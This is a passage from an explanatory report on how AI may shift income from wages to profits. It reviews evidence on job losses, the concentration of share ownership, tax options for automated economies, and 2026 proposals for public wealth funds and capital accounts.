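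The Danish and American findings can both be true, because the studies cover different people. Most of the Danish workers already had jobs, while the American losses were among people trying to get one. The Danish comparison of AI users with non-users would also miss any loss that hit both groups equally, such as a fall in the going wage for all accountants. The ADP study has no data on who uses AI, so its estimate of AI's effect includes anything else that happened to exposed occupations after 2022. Both studies mainly cover chatbots that answer questions. Agents that complete a day's work unaided came later, and by Ide and Talamàs's reasoning their effects on beginners could be quite different.

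### Call centres and announced layoffs

Call centres are a useful test because AI chatbots do much the same work as the staff. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that global call centre employment had fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak, after more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who moved on went to other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. This is close to what the scenario predicts for people whose skills lose value.

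The figures have no comparison group, though, so they can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of weak demand or customers' preference for apps and websites. The decline is not universal either. Contact centres and business process firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the country's industry association (The Straits Times, November 2026).

Companies' own explanations for layoffs are less reliable. According to *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese digest of press reports, American employers blamed AI for 121,401 of the 617,189 job cuts they announced between January and October 2026. That is more than twice the number for all of 2025, but fewer than one in every thousand American jobs. The monthly average was about 13,300 through September but the October total was only 1,265, a drop that can't be explained by a change in what AI can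 do. An employer may find it easier to tell investors about AI than about falling sales, while others automate without announcing cuts, by not replacing people who leave.

### Who owns the shares

If AI does move income from wages to profits, the effect on inequality depends on who owns the companies. The richest tenth of American households own 88% of the stocks that households hold outside retirement accounts (Liverance, 2026, *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead*). The bottom half owned 1.1% in early 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*). Within the richest tenth, the top 1% held $28.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2025 (Federal Reserve, *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%*) and the next 9% held $20.9 trillion (Federal Reserve, *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the 90th to 99th*). The averages below assume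 134 million households.

| Households, by wealth | Share of stocks and funds | Average holding |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 51% | $21 million |
| Next 9% | 37% | $1.7 million |
| Next 40% | 11% | $110,000 |
| Bottom half | 1% | $9,000 |

A 10% rise in share prices therefore adds about $2.1 million to the average household in the top 1% and $900 to the average household in the bottom half. Counting retirement accounts would make the distribution somewhat more equal, since many middle-class families own shares only through them. According to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts*, the figures do cover stakes in unlisted corporations, so in principle they include the holdings of AI founders and employees before a company goes public.

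Ownership of the leading AI companies varies considerably. Investment funds that serve millions of savers hold much of NVIDIA, and its founder, Jensen Huang, owns between 3% and 4%. Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13% of Meta in 2025 but controlled about 61% of the votes. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left its charitable foundation with 26%, Microsoft with about 27%, and employees and other investors with 47%. Later funding rounds have diluted these stakes. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, and Amazon is another large shareholder.

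Many people own a little of OpenAI and Anthropic through shares in bigger companies. If Microsoft's shares were distributed like American households' stocks in general, $27 of every $100 of OpenAI's value would belong to Microsoft's shareholders, with about $14 of that going to the top 1% of households and 30 cents to the bottom half.

### Wealth from revenue and wealth from share prices

A company's owners can get richer through profits or through a rise in the company's value. If an AI supplier makes and keeps $1 billion in profit, its owners are $1 billion richer, and customers have paid that money. If investors double their forecast of next year's profits, the value of a $30 billion company may rise to $60 billion overnight, even if no employer has saved any money on wages.

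Most of the recent gains probably came from rising asset prices. The top 1%'s stocks and funds rose in value by $5 trillion between the first and third quarters of 2025. NVIDIA, which makes the largest profits of any AI supplier, would need about 16 years to earn that much at its operating profit of late 2026. The $5 trillion includes companies of every kind, so it doesn't measure AI wealth alone, but AI drove much of the rally. The rally helped push stocks to a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026).

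Such gains can vanish. The richest 0.1% of households lost about $350 billion on their stocks in the first three months of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%*, and AI shares fell sharply again that autumn. NVIDIA's profits are real, but they also depend partly on investors' hopes, because developers such as Anthropic pay for some of their computing with money invested in the expectation of future customers. If employers never save enough on wages, or gain enough in sales, to justify that investment, the investors will have enriched chip makers at their own expense, and workers will have lost little.

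### The evidence for each step

| Step in the scenario | Evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Firms use AI to do whole tasks | Shown | Automation is common in usage data, though not every automated task costs a job |
| Employers need fewer people | Mixed | Losses among beginners and call centre staff, none among Danish users |
| AI lowers workers' share of income | Mixed | The US share is falling, but the decline began two decades before generative AI |
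| Suppliers keep much of the gain | Mixed | Large profits for chip makers, small or negative ones for some developers |
| The owners are already rich | Shown | The top tenth of households own 88% of stocks |
| Large fortunes grow faster than others | Mixed | True since 2019, but largely because of share prices |
| Workers lose political power because employers no longer need them | Missing | Employers still need most workers |

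According to Federal Reserve data in Osmonbekov's report, the wealth of the top 0.1% has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1% has grown by 68%. A few years of rising share prices would produce this gap even if AI never replaced any workers, because the very richest hold more of their wealth in companies. For the scenario to be right, the gap would have to keep growing after share prices settle.

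### Which figures would move first

Hiring is likely to change first, because not replacing someone who leaves is easier than dismissing people or cutting pay. Payroll data can show this within months. If AI is causing young workers' difficulties, the losses should spread to experienced people in the same occupations as agents improve, and firms that use agents heavily should cut hiring more than similar firms that don't. If the pandemic hiring boom is the cause, young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI should recover as the boom's effects wear off. Any effect of AI should be easiest to find in office work, since more educated workers are more likely to use it. Barr reports that in the Federal Reserve's household survey, 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those who had not gone beyond high school.

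*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) predicts how pay would change for three groups of workers while AI is partway through taking over a kind of work. People whom AI can replace, such as translators and programmers who do routine work, would earn less as AI gets cheaper. Wages of doctors, teachers and others who use AI but neither build it nor compete with it would grow in line with the economy. Pay for people who build AI would grow faster than the economy, because other employers would have to bid against AI companies for them.

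In Jackson and Kanik's model, the ratio between the pay of builders and the pay of replaceable workers depends only on how productive AI production is, not on the size of either group. The ratio is proportional to A^(1/c), where A is that productivity and c is the builders' share of the cost of making AI. If c is one half, doubling A quadruples the ratio. The exact numbers depend on the model's simplifications, but the pattern is specific enough to check. Jackson and Kanik expect translators' pay to fall and AI engineers' pay to rise at the same time, whereas a general slump in office work would lower translators' pay without raising AI engineers' pay.

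The national labour share might not show growing inequality among workers at all, because an AI engineer's pay counts as labour income just as a translator's does. In the competitive version of the model, workers of one kind or another receive all income, so inequality among them can grow a great deal while the labour share stays at 100%. Data on pay by occupation would show the change earlier, provided that statisticians also count the stock that AI companies give their staff.

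## Taxing the gains and paying them out

When the imaginary translation agency replaces six translators with software, the government loses tax revenue too. Suppose it taxes wages at 30% and profits at 17.5%. Before the agency adopts the software, its $700,000 of wages and $200,000 of profit yield $245,000 in tax. Afterwards, $200,000 of wages, $550,000 of profit and the supplier's $150,000 fee yield at most $182,500. Total income is still $900,000, but tax revenue has fallen by a quarter, and six people may need support until they find work. If the supplier pays its tax in another country, tax revenue falls by more than a third.

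Many governments could face this problem on a national scale, because wages are their main source of tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, work out the most that a tax on wages could ever raise. A higher rate takes more of each dollar, but people respond by working less. If s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people cut their work when they keep less of their pay, the maximum revenue as a share of output is

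s / (1 + ε × s)

With an ε of 0.5, a tax on wages can raise at most 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, and 26% when it is 30%. All American taxes together raise about 25% of output. At a labour share of 30%, a wage tax could therefore only just pay for today's government, and the rate would have to be 87%.

Revenue might still grow in dollars if AI makes the economy grow fast enough. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) treats the outcome as highly uncertain and assesses how several combinations of faster growth, job losses, greater inequality and a higher capital share would affect US federal debt.

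### Six taxes compared

The table draws mainly on Korinek and Lockwood's analysis of what could replace taxes on wages.

| Tax on | Who bears it | How people avoid it | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | Everyone who spends, including owners of old fortunes | Unrecorded sales, doing things at home | Partial or full automation, while people do most of the consuming |
| Capital income | Owners at first, workers later if saving falls | Saving less, investing abroad | Either, if consumption taxes have reached their limit |
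| Existing wealth, once | Owners | Leaving early, undervaluing assets | Either, but hard to repeat |
| Excess profits | Owners of monopolies and scarce assets | Moving profits, presenting them as a reward for risk | Either, and more useful as the capital share rises |
| Computing power | Firms that use AI, and their customers | Building data centres elsewhere | Mainly full automation, once machines absorb most output |
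| AI usage (tokens) | Users | Running open models privately | Partial or full automation, on sales to households only |

Korinek and Lockwood prefer consumption taxes because they don't discourage saving. Suppose someone can buy $100 of goods now, or save the money at 10% and buy $110 of goods next year. A 25% consumption tax reduces these amounts to $80 and $88, so waiting still pays 10%. A 20% tax on the return leaves $100 now or $108 next year, so waiting pays only 8%. A permanent 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a single 20% levy on all existing wealth. A consumption tax takes a larger share of income from poor people than from rich people, because poor people spend more of what they earn, but if the government pays the money back in equal sums, the tax and payments together are still progressive.

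A tax on excess profits can also avoid discouraging ordinary investment. Suppose the government refunds 40% of whatever a company invests and takes 40% of whatever comes back. On a project that turns $100 into $105, the company puts in $60 and gets $63, so it still earns 5%. On a project that turns $100 into $150, the government puts in $40 and gets $60. But a 50% return may be the one success among many failures, so the government has to refund its share of failed investments just as reliably. Land, radio spectrum and unique datasets are easier to tax because taxing them doesn't reduce the supply. However, Trammell and Patel point out that a tax on natural resources cannot collect more than the resources earn, which is only about 5% of world income.

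A tax on tokens would discourage businesses from using a productive tool if they had to pay it. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax only households' use, through existing sales or value-added taxes. This would raise little at present. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A 10% tax on a full year's revenue at that rate would come to about $20 per American, even counting sales to businesses worldwide.

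Korinek and Lockwood see taxes on computing power and robots as a second choice for raising money while people still consume most of what the economy produces, because these taxes fall on equipment. But if AI systems, or a few owners who already have everything they want, put nearly all output into building more machines, there will be few wages and little consumption left to tax. The government would then have to tax the machines.

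Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing machines to harvesting a tree. Suppose a stock of machines worth 100 grows to 120 in a year. A 4% tax on the total yields 4.8 and leaves 115.2 to grow, while an 11% tax yields 13.2 and leaves 106.8. The higher rate pays people more for the first 14 years, but less in every year after that. In their simplest model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at about 4% a year. If people care more about keeping consumption steady over time, the best rate in this example is 11%. Both results assume that the government can still make whoever controls the machines pay.

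### The case for taxing capital worldwide

Trammell and Patel want governments to tax capital at rates that rise with a person's wealth. They argue that full automation would remove the main reason for letting people keep high incomes, which is to reward hard work and enterprise. In a note added in January 2026, they accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, would cause no inefficiency in a fully automated economy. But the investors with the highest returns could still end up owning nearly everything, and Trammell and Patel want to spread power as well as income. If consumption tax rates rose with spending, rich people who expected a later government to cut the rates could also delay their spending until then.

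They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and add to small ones. People would have spent about half of the money they leave if they had lived as long as they planned for, so taxing that money should reduce saving by less than taxing the living does.

The main obstacle to taxing the gains is that capital can move. A factory may stay where it is, but its owner can put new money elsewhere. Suppose an investor has $100 million in each of two countries, one raises its tax, and the investor reinvests all returns in the other. At a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about eight years. At a return of 100% a year, it has three times as much after one year.

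Full automation would also let owners build factories far from any skilled workforce, perhaps in international waters or space. Other countries can put pressure on today's tax havens because the havens' economies are small, but a haven full of robot factories might outgrow the countries trying to pressure it. Trammell and Patel hope AI will help governments monitor and enforce a global agreement, but they call this hope tenuous.

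### Why workers might pay a tax on capital

Albrecht objects that even a perfect global agreement would only stop capital from moving. People could still avoid the tax by saving less, which would leave workers with fewer machines to use.

Suppose savers insist on a return of 3% after tax and machines lose 5% of their value each year, so firms pay 8% a year to use capital. Of every $100 of income, workers receive $65 and owners of capital receive $35, and the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is 1. If the government taxes the return after depreciation at 40%, people save less until capital is scarce enough to earn 5% before tax, which leaves savers with their 3%. Firms then pay 10% to use capital, so they use less of it. Income falls from $100 to $89, and wages fall from $65 to $58. The tax raises $6, so even if workers receive all of it, they have $64 instead of $65.

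Albrecht adds that Trammell and Patel's own forecast makes this problem worse. They expect capital to grow without limit, which requires people to keep supplying it as long as the return is high enough. If people supply capital that readily, they will also withdraw it readily when a tax lowers the return. A given tax also shrinks the stock of machines more when machines can easily replace people.

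Workers lose less from a capital tax if savers will accept a return below 3%. In Moll and colleagues' model of automation, savers accept a lower return when there is less capital, so owners would bear part of the tax. Workers also have less to lose as wages become a smaller part of their income, and under full automation the main drawback of the tax would be slower growth. Until then, Albrecht's argument against taxing ordinary returns is a good one. It doesn't apply to steady consumption taxes or well-designed taxes on excess profits, because neither changes the reward for new saving. These would be better taxes if the only aim were to raise money, but a tax on capital makes more sense for people who, like Trammell and Patel, mainly want to stop a few families from owning everything.

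### Two models of redistribution from 2026

Jackson and Kanik look for taxes that would leave no group of workers worse off than before AI. In their model, the government taxes people whose pay rises because they build AI, and gives the money to people whom AI can replace. How the tax changes over time depends on the goal. The table uses illustrative figures, with equal numbers of workers in both groups.

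| | Before AI | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of a replaceable worker | 50 | 42 | 30 | 20 |
| Pay of an AI builder | 100 | 120 | 200 | 600 |
| Tax on builders that keeps the other group at 50 | 0% | 7% | 10% | 5% |
| Tax on builders that gives both groups the same percentage gain | 0% | 10% | 23% | 31% |

Only preventing losses requires a tax that rises and then falls, because builders' pay eventually grows much faster than the other group's shortfall. Sharing the gains equally requires a tax that keeps rising. Both results assume that taxes don't affect how much people work, so they understate the cost of redistribution.

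Jackson and Kanik find that if one company has a monopoly on AI, taxing its profits isn't enough at first to keep replaceable workers at their old standard of living, because the workers' losses grow faster than the profits. A government would also have to tax the builders. Later, the monopolist's profits become large enough to cover the workers' losses without any other tax.

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) examine which income will be left to share once AI can do all essential work. Software can be copied onto any suitable machine, so in their model the physical equipment it runs on, such as chips and robots, becomes the bottleneck, and the share of income going to its owners rises towards 100%. They conclude that lasting redistribution has to share out this income, either through a basic income that is funded by capital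 taxes and rises with capital income, or by giving everyone a stake in the equipment. They deliberately leave out how people decide what to save, so their model suggests where governments will find the money but cannot show how much of it a tax would destroy, which is the question Albrecht raises.

### What the money could pay for

Wage insurance replaces part of the income someone loses when they have to take a lower-paying job. If a translator's salary falls from $70,000 to $50,000, a scheme that covers half the loss pays $10,000 a year. This costs much less than replacing a whole salary, but it doesn't help people who can't find work. Wage subsidies can help some of them by making people cheaper to hire, although the government has to pay more as machines get cheaper. Public services such as child care help people whether or not they have a job, and can also create jobs.

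A basic income goes to everyone without conditions. Korinek and Lockwood cite research on whether payments should instead depend on working once wages have collapsed. It found that a work requirement is justified only if work has benefits that people don't take into account, such as giving structure to daily life or making politics more stable. Otherwise, people are better off choosing for themselves whether to work.

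A hypothetical economy can help estimate how large a basic income could be. It produces $90,000 a year per person, roughly the American figure, and people consume two-thirds of that. The government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 17.5%, which together raise 25% of output. AI then raises output by 20% but lowers the labour share from 60% to 40%, and a few people own all the capital. The government adds a consumption tax, but a tenth of spending escapes it. It uses the money to keep public services at 25% of output and divides the rest equally.

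| Dollars per person per year | Before AI | No new tax | 15% consumption tax | 38% consumption tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 90,000 | 108,000 | 108,000 | 108,000 |
| Wages before tax | 54,000 | 43,200 | 43,200 | 43,200 |
| Revenue from existing taxes | 22,500 | 24,300 | 24,300 | 24,300 |
| Revenue from consumption tax | 0 | 0 | 9,700 | 24,600 |
| Public services | 22,500 | 24,300 | 27,000 | 27,000 |
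| Basic income | 0 | 0 | 7,000 | 21,900 |
| What wages and basic income buy | 37,800 | 30,200 | 32,400 | 37,800 |

The 38% tax applies to $64,800 of spending per person and raises $24,600. Public services cost $2,700 of that, which leaves about $1,830 a month for a basic income. This is just enough for people who live on average wages to buy as much as they did before AI. The owners can still consume about 50% more than before, so the economy has gained enough to compensate everybody.

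The 38% rate is very high, though. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace every current American tax, while this tax would be added to the existing ones. The example also assumes that nobody works less because of the new tax or the basic income. If growth were slower or the labour share fell further, the rate would have to be higher.

### Countries without AI companies

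A country that imports its AI has less to tax because the suppliers' profits go abroad. In Growiec and colleagues' framework, it makes no difference to such a country's people whether foreigners own the AI or the AI owns itself.

A country can still tax the use of AI within its borders, for example through a digital services tax, and a monopoly supplier might pay much of it. Suppose a firm will pay at most $20 for AI that replaces an hour of work. If the government adds a $4 tax, the supplier can charge at most $16, or the firm will go back to hiring people. If suppliers compete and sell at cost, local users pay the tax instead.

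Rich countries could also share their revenue with poorer ones. In late 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA was earning about $310 billion a year in operating profits. A 20% levy would raise $62 billion, less than $8 for each person in the world, or $62 each for the poorest billion. A meaningful payment to everyone would require a much broader tax or much larger AI profits. Trammell and Patel expect redistribution between countries to become more valuable as poor countries stop catching up, but they consider it even more utopian than a global tax on capital.

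### Proposals and votes in 2026

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic head Dario Amodei argues that AI could bring very fast growth and very high inequality at the same time, so governments should worry less about encouraging growth and more about sharing it. He recommends wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and better data on job losses. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he suggests long-term support such as a basic income, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax.

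The essay gives no tax rates, and the revenue would depend heavily on which tax is chosen. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, so a tax on its operating profit for that quarter would have raised nothing. Its shareholders would owe a capital gains tax, but usually only when they sell their shares.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also promised $200 million for research and trials of promising policies. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* summarises the company's plan in three stages. Capital accounts and wage insurance would start now. More generous unemployment insurance would follow if job losses reached the level of a recession. Basic income and new taxes would come only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels, and Anthropic says it is less certain about this last stage.

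By waiting, governments avoid raising taxes for a crisis that may never come. But new taxes take years to design and collect, and Korinek and Lockwood recommend strengthening consumption taxes before the money is needed. Income could also shift substantially from wages to profits without unprecedented unemployment if displaced workers found worse-paid jobs.

Proposals in the US Congress range from taxes on tokens to an excise tax on data centres' energy use (Roll Call, *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026). One bill would tax tokens to pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists many more options for local, state and federal governments, including taxes on data brokers, robotaxis and windfall profits.

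The biggest test so far of a tax on very large fortunes was California's vote on Proposition 40 in November 2026. The measure would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. The health care workers' union behind it expected it to raise $100 billion, about $2,600 per Californian, mostly for health care. Voters rejected it by 52.8% to 47.2% (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*). Opponents, including Governor Gavin Newsom, warned that billionaires would leave and take their income tax payments with them. That risk is especially high for a single state, because its residents can move away without leaving the country.

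Voters in three states supported other taxes on the rich, so the vote on California's wealth tax doesn't show that Americans oppose such taxes in general. On the same ballot, Californians kept a higher tax on incomes above $371,000, as LAist reports in *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026). Washington's voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado's adopted higher rates for high incomes. These campaigns cost far less than the one over the wealth tax, whose opponents outspent its supporters by ten to one. It is therefore hard to tell how much the results differed because of the type of tax and how much because of the spending. Income taxes also miss much of the new AI wealth, since a founder whose shares rise by $1 billion owes no income tax on the gain until the shares are sold.

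The union plans to try again in 2028, but Californians narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on people's financial assets. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that state lawmakers cannot override the ban, so only another popular vote can lift it.

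## Giving the public and workers a share of ownership

A tax takes part of the owners' income each year, whereas ownership gives people a share of that income directly. If the ten translators at the imaginary agency had owned shares in it, they would have received part of the extra $350,000 a year that the replacing tool added to profit. Their pay fell by $200,000 a year in total, so they would have needed 57% of the shares to break even.

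Income from ownership also rises with the capital share, without anyone having to vote for the increase. A public fund that owns a tenth of a country's capital earns 3.5% of national income when the capital share is 35%, and 7% when it is 70%.

Shares may also carry votes, which can change the choice of tool. An outside owner would buy the tool that replaces translators, because it yields $550,000 of profit, compared with $230,000 for the tool that extends their work. Translators who owned the whole agency would count their pay as well as the profit. Together they would earn $1,150,000 with the tool that extends their work and $1,050,000 with the tool that replaces translators, including what the six who left earn elsewhere.

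Owning the agency helps the translators much less if the supplier triples its fee, because the agency's profit then rises by only $50,000. The translators would need shares in the supplier too. Most proposals from 2026 therefore concern the AI companies themselves.

### The case for acting early

Huang and Manning argue in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* for predistribution, which spreads ownership or earning power before income arises. Huang is a researcher at Anthropic, and Manning works at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Their main argument is that if governments wait until most people need support, the owners of AI may be powerful enough to avoid taxes, and everyone else may be too weak to insist on them. Assets that people already hold, by contrast, can keep growing and producing income.

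These proposals take their ideal from the philosopher John Rawls, who preferred a "property-owning democracy", where many people hold capital and skills, to a welfare state that leaves wealth concentrated. Their main American precedent is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave veterans education, home loans and business loans. Only part of that example carries over to AI, because a degree may lose its value if machines can do its holder's job, while a house keeps its value.

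Early action also needs political support while most people still have jobs. Huang and Manning accept that a basic income could count as predistribution if it came soon enough for people to invest the money, but doubt that voters would back one before labour markets collapse. A public fund faces the same difficulty.

### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the largest proposal, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in the US Senate in June 2026. It would cover companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or AI models that took at least 10²⁵ calculations to train. These would include NVIDIA as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

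Each company would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the government half of the company. In an example from *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique by the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the government, so somebody who owned 10% would then own 5%. The company would also have to match any shares it issued later, including those it gave to staff. If it underpaid, the government's claim would rise to 60%.

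The government would receive a proportional amount of each class of share, so founders could not keep control through special voting shares. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI operations, although large corporate separations usually take a year or more. If Meta's AI business kept the same share classes after the split, Mark Zuckerberg's share of the votes would fall from 61% to about 30%.

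A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and choose directors for each company's board. The president would nominate its members from lists that congressional leaders submit, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the other shareholders' expense. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any shareholder decision but would need support from at least one other shareholder to pass one. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders gives this influence over the technology as a reason to take stock instead of taxing profits.

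The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and no later action. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill is unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress.

The idea is more popular outside Congress. In a Verasight survey of 1,690 American adults, 69% agreed that AI companies should have to give half of their shares to a publicly owned fund, as Stanciuc paraphrases the question (*69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, July 2026). Stanciuc also warns that the wording of such questions affects the answers. Support may fall once opponents campaign against the idea, as they did against California's wealth tax.

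### What the fund would pay

Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. That assumes the fund pays out 5% a year, which the bill allows. This would be $350 billion a year before running costs. A more cautious payout of 4% would give about 340 million people roughly $820 each. Congress would have to approve the spending and could use the money for health care, education or housing instead of direct payments.

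It isn't clear where the cash would come from. The fund would own half of each company, so it could collect $350 billion in dividends only if the companies paid out $700 billion in total, more than twice NVIDIA's yearly operating profit. Will Rinehart of AEI, quoted in Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*, does not expect AI companies to pay normal dividends "for a very long time". The bill does not require the fund to sell shares to make its payments. If the fund sold 5% of its remaining shares each year, it would have about half of them left after 14 years, though they might be worth more by then.

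The transfer of wealth would be much larger than the yearly payment suggests. The table assumes that American households own all the shares in these companies, in the same proportions as they own stocks in general, and that the companies' total value doesn't change.

| Households, by wealth | Average loss on existing shares | Average claim on the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | $2.7 million | $52,000 |
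| Next 9% | $215,000 | $52,000 |
| Next 40% | $14,000 | $52,000 |
| Bottom half | $1,000 | $52,000 |

Nobody could sell this claim or borrow against it, so for most families it would be worth less than $52,000 in the bank. It also could not replace a wage. At a 4% payout, paying everyone the $21,900 basic income from the earlier tax example would take a fund of about $186 trillion, roughly as much as all the wealth American households own. If AI companies became ten times as valuable, the Sanders fund would pay about $8,200 a person.

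### Smaller stakes

OpenAI has also proposed a public wealth fund, in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The paper calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and leaves open how to pay for the fund. In the main passage, which Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would invest both in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and might pay the returns to citizens. Gardels also mentions Sam Altman's earlier idea of a yearly tax of 2.5% of large companies' market value, payable in shares.

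According to a July 2026 report, OpenAI had offered the US government 5% of the company and wanted other AI companies to do the same. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* reported that none of them had indicated they would. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) gives industry estimates of 1% to 5% for the voluntary stakes under discussion.

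The next table applies each proposal to the same companies, which would be worth $14 trillion if a half share in them is worth $7 trillion. Payments are 4% of the fund's value.

| Proposal | Public stake | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest voluntary stake | 1% | $16 |
| OpenAI's offer, if every company joined | 5% | $82 |
| Altman's 2.5% yearly tax, after ten years | 22% | $370 |
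| Sanders bill | 50% | $820 |

President Trump said a public stake "would be a beautiful thing" (Axios' *Trump*, 2026), but the administration had not decided how to hold one. Semafor found that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put shares into children's savings accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a national fund.

The Trump administration has already taken stakes in more than two dozen companies, according to *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026). The best known is a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel. By July 2026, that stake was worth five times the $8.9 billion the government had paid, or about $130 for each American, but the government has not paid any of it out to the public. Wilkins and Tucker favour public ownership but criticize the lack of public debate about these deals. *Trump turned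 the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026) reports that progressives are already considering how they would use such stakes after the 2028 election.

Britain needs a different approach because the leading AI companies are mostly foreign. The Labour MP Liam Byrne proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would receive a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data helps a private project. Byrne (2026), in *A Piece of the Machine*, points out that Microsoft has been offered grid connections as late as 2033, so the state could offer a quicker connection in exchange for shares. Such a trade would avoid taking property without payment. But a stake in a British data centre would earn a share of the profit on computing, while the profits on models and chips would still go abroad.

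### Alaska, Norway and Sweden

Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. According to figures in Sanders's bill, the payment ranged from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, although more people worked part-time. The fund holds over $89 billion, so 5% of it would be about $6,000 for each resident. Most of what the state withdraws now pays for public services instead of dividends.

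Norway taxes oil profits at 78% and invests the proceeds in a fund worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. The fund pays no dividends to individuals, but covers roughly a fifth to a quarter of the government's budget. Huang and Manning link the fund to Norway's low inequality. It can explain only part of that, because incomes in Norway were already fairly equal when the fund received its first deposit in 1996. Strong unions and public services also contributed greatly to that equality.

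Norway's fund owns small stakes in thousands of foreign companies and may not hold more than 10% of any of them, so it can't run them. It buys the shares at market prices with tax money. A government could use taxes on AI profits to buy shares in the same way, without diluting existing shareholders. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) objects that AI companies are very different from the industries behind funds such as Norway's and Alaska's. One important difference is that researchers and new investment can leave the country, unlike oil.

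Sweden came closest to moving large companies into collective ownership. In 1976 the country's main union federation backed a plan by the economist Rudolf Meidner. Each year, larger companies would have issued new shares worth 20% of their profits to funds controlled by employees. If a company's annual profit were 10% of its value, the new shares would be worth 2% of its value each year, and the funds would own half the company after about 34 years, compared with about 27 years under Altman's 2.5% tax.

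Swedish businesses fought the plan, and the law that parliament passed in 1983 was much weaker. It set up five regional funds that bought shares with money from a tax on profits and a levy on payrolls. The funds never owned more than a few per cent of the stock market, and paid nothing directly to individual workers. A centre-right government abolished them after the 1991 election, and much of the money went to research foundations. Swedish share prices rose strongly in the 1980s, so the funds did not obviously drive investors away. But they were too small to show what Meidner's original plan would have done.

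### Individual capital accounts

A government can also give each person an investment account instead of running one large fund. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that Anthropic has proposed "universal pre-distributive capital accounts". In the United States, a 2025 law created Trump Accounts, in which the government deposits $1,000 for each child born between 2025 and 2028. The money goes into funds that track American shares. At a 5% return after inflation, the $1,000 would grow to about $2,400 by the child's 18th birthday.

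If every AI company gave up 5% of its shares and the government divided them among America's roughly 73 million children, each child would receive shares worth about $9,600. Translators who lost their jobs would receive nothing unless they had children.

Britain gave children born between 2002 and early 2011 accounts, most with at least £250 in them, then ended the scheme to save money. Hundreds of thousands of those children are now adults who have never claimed their accounts, which are worth about £2,000 each on average. A universal scheme therefore needs a way to find account owners.

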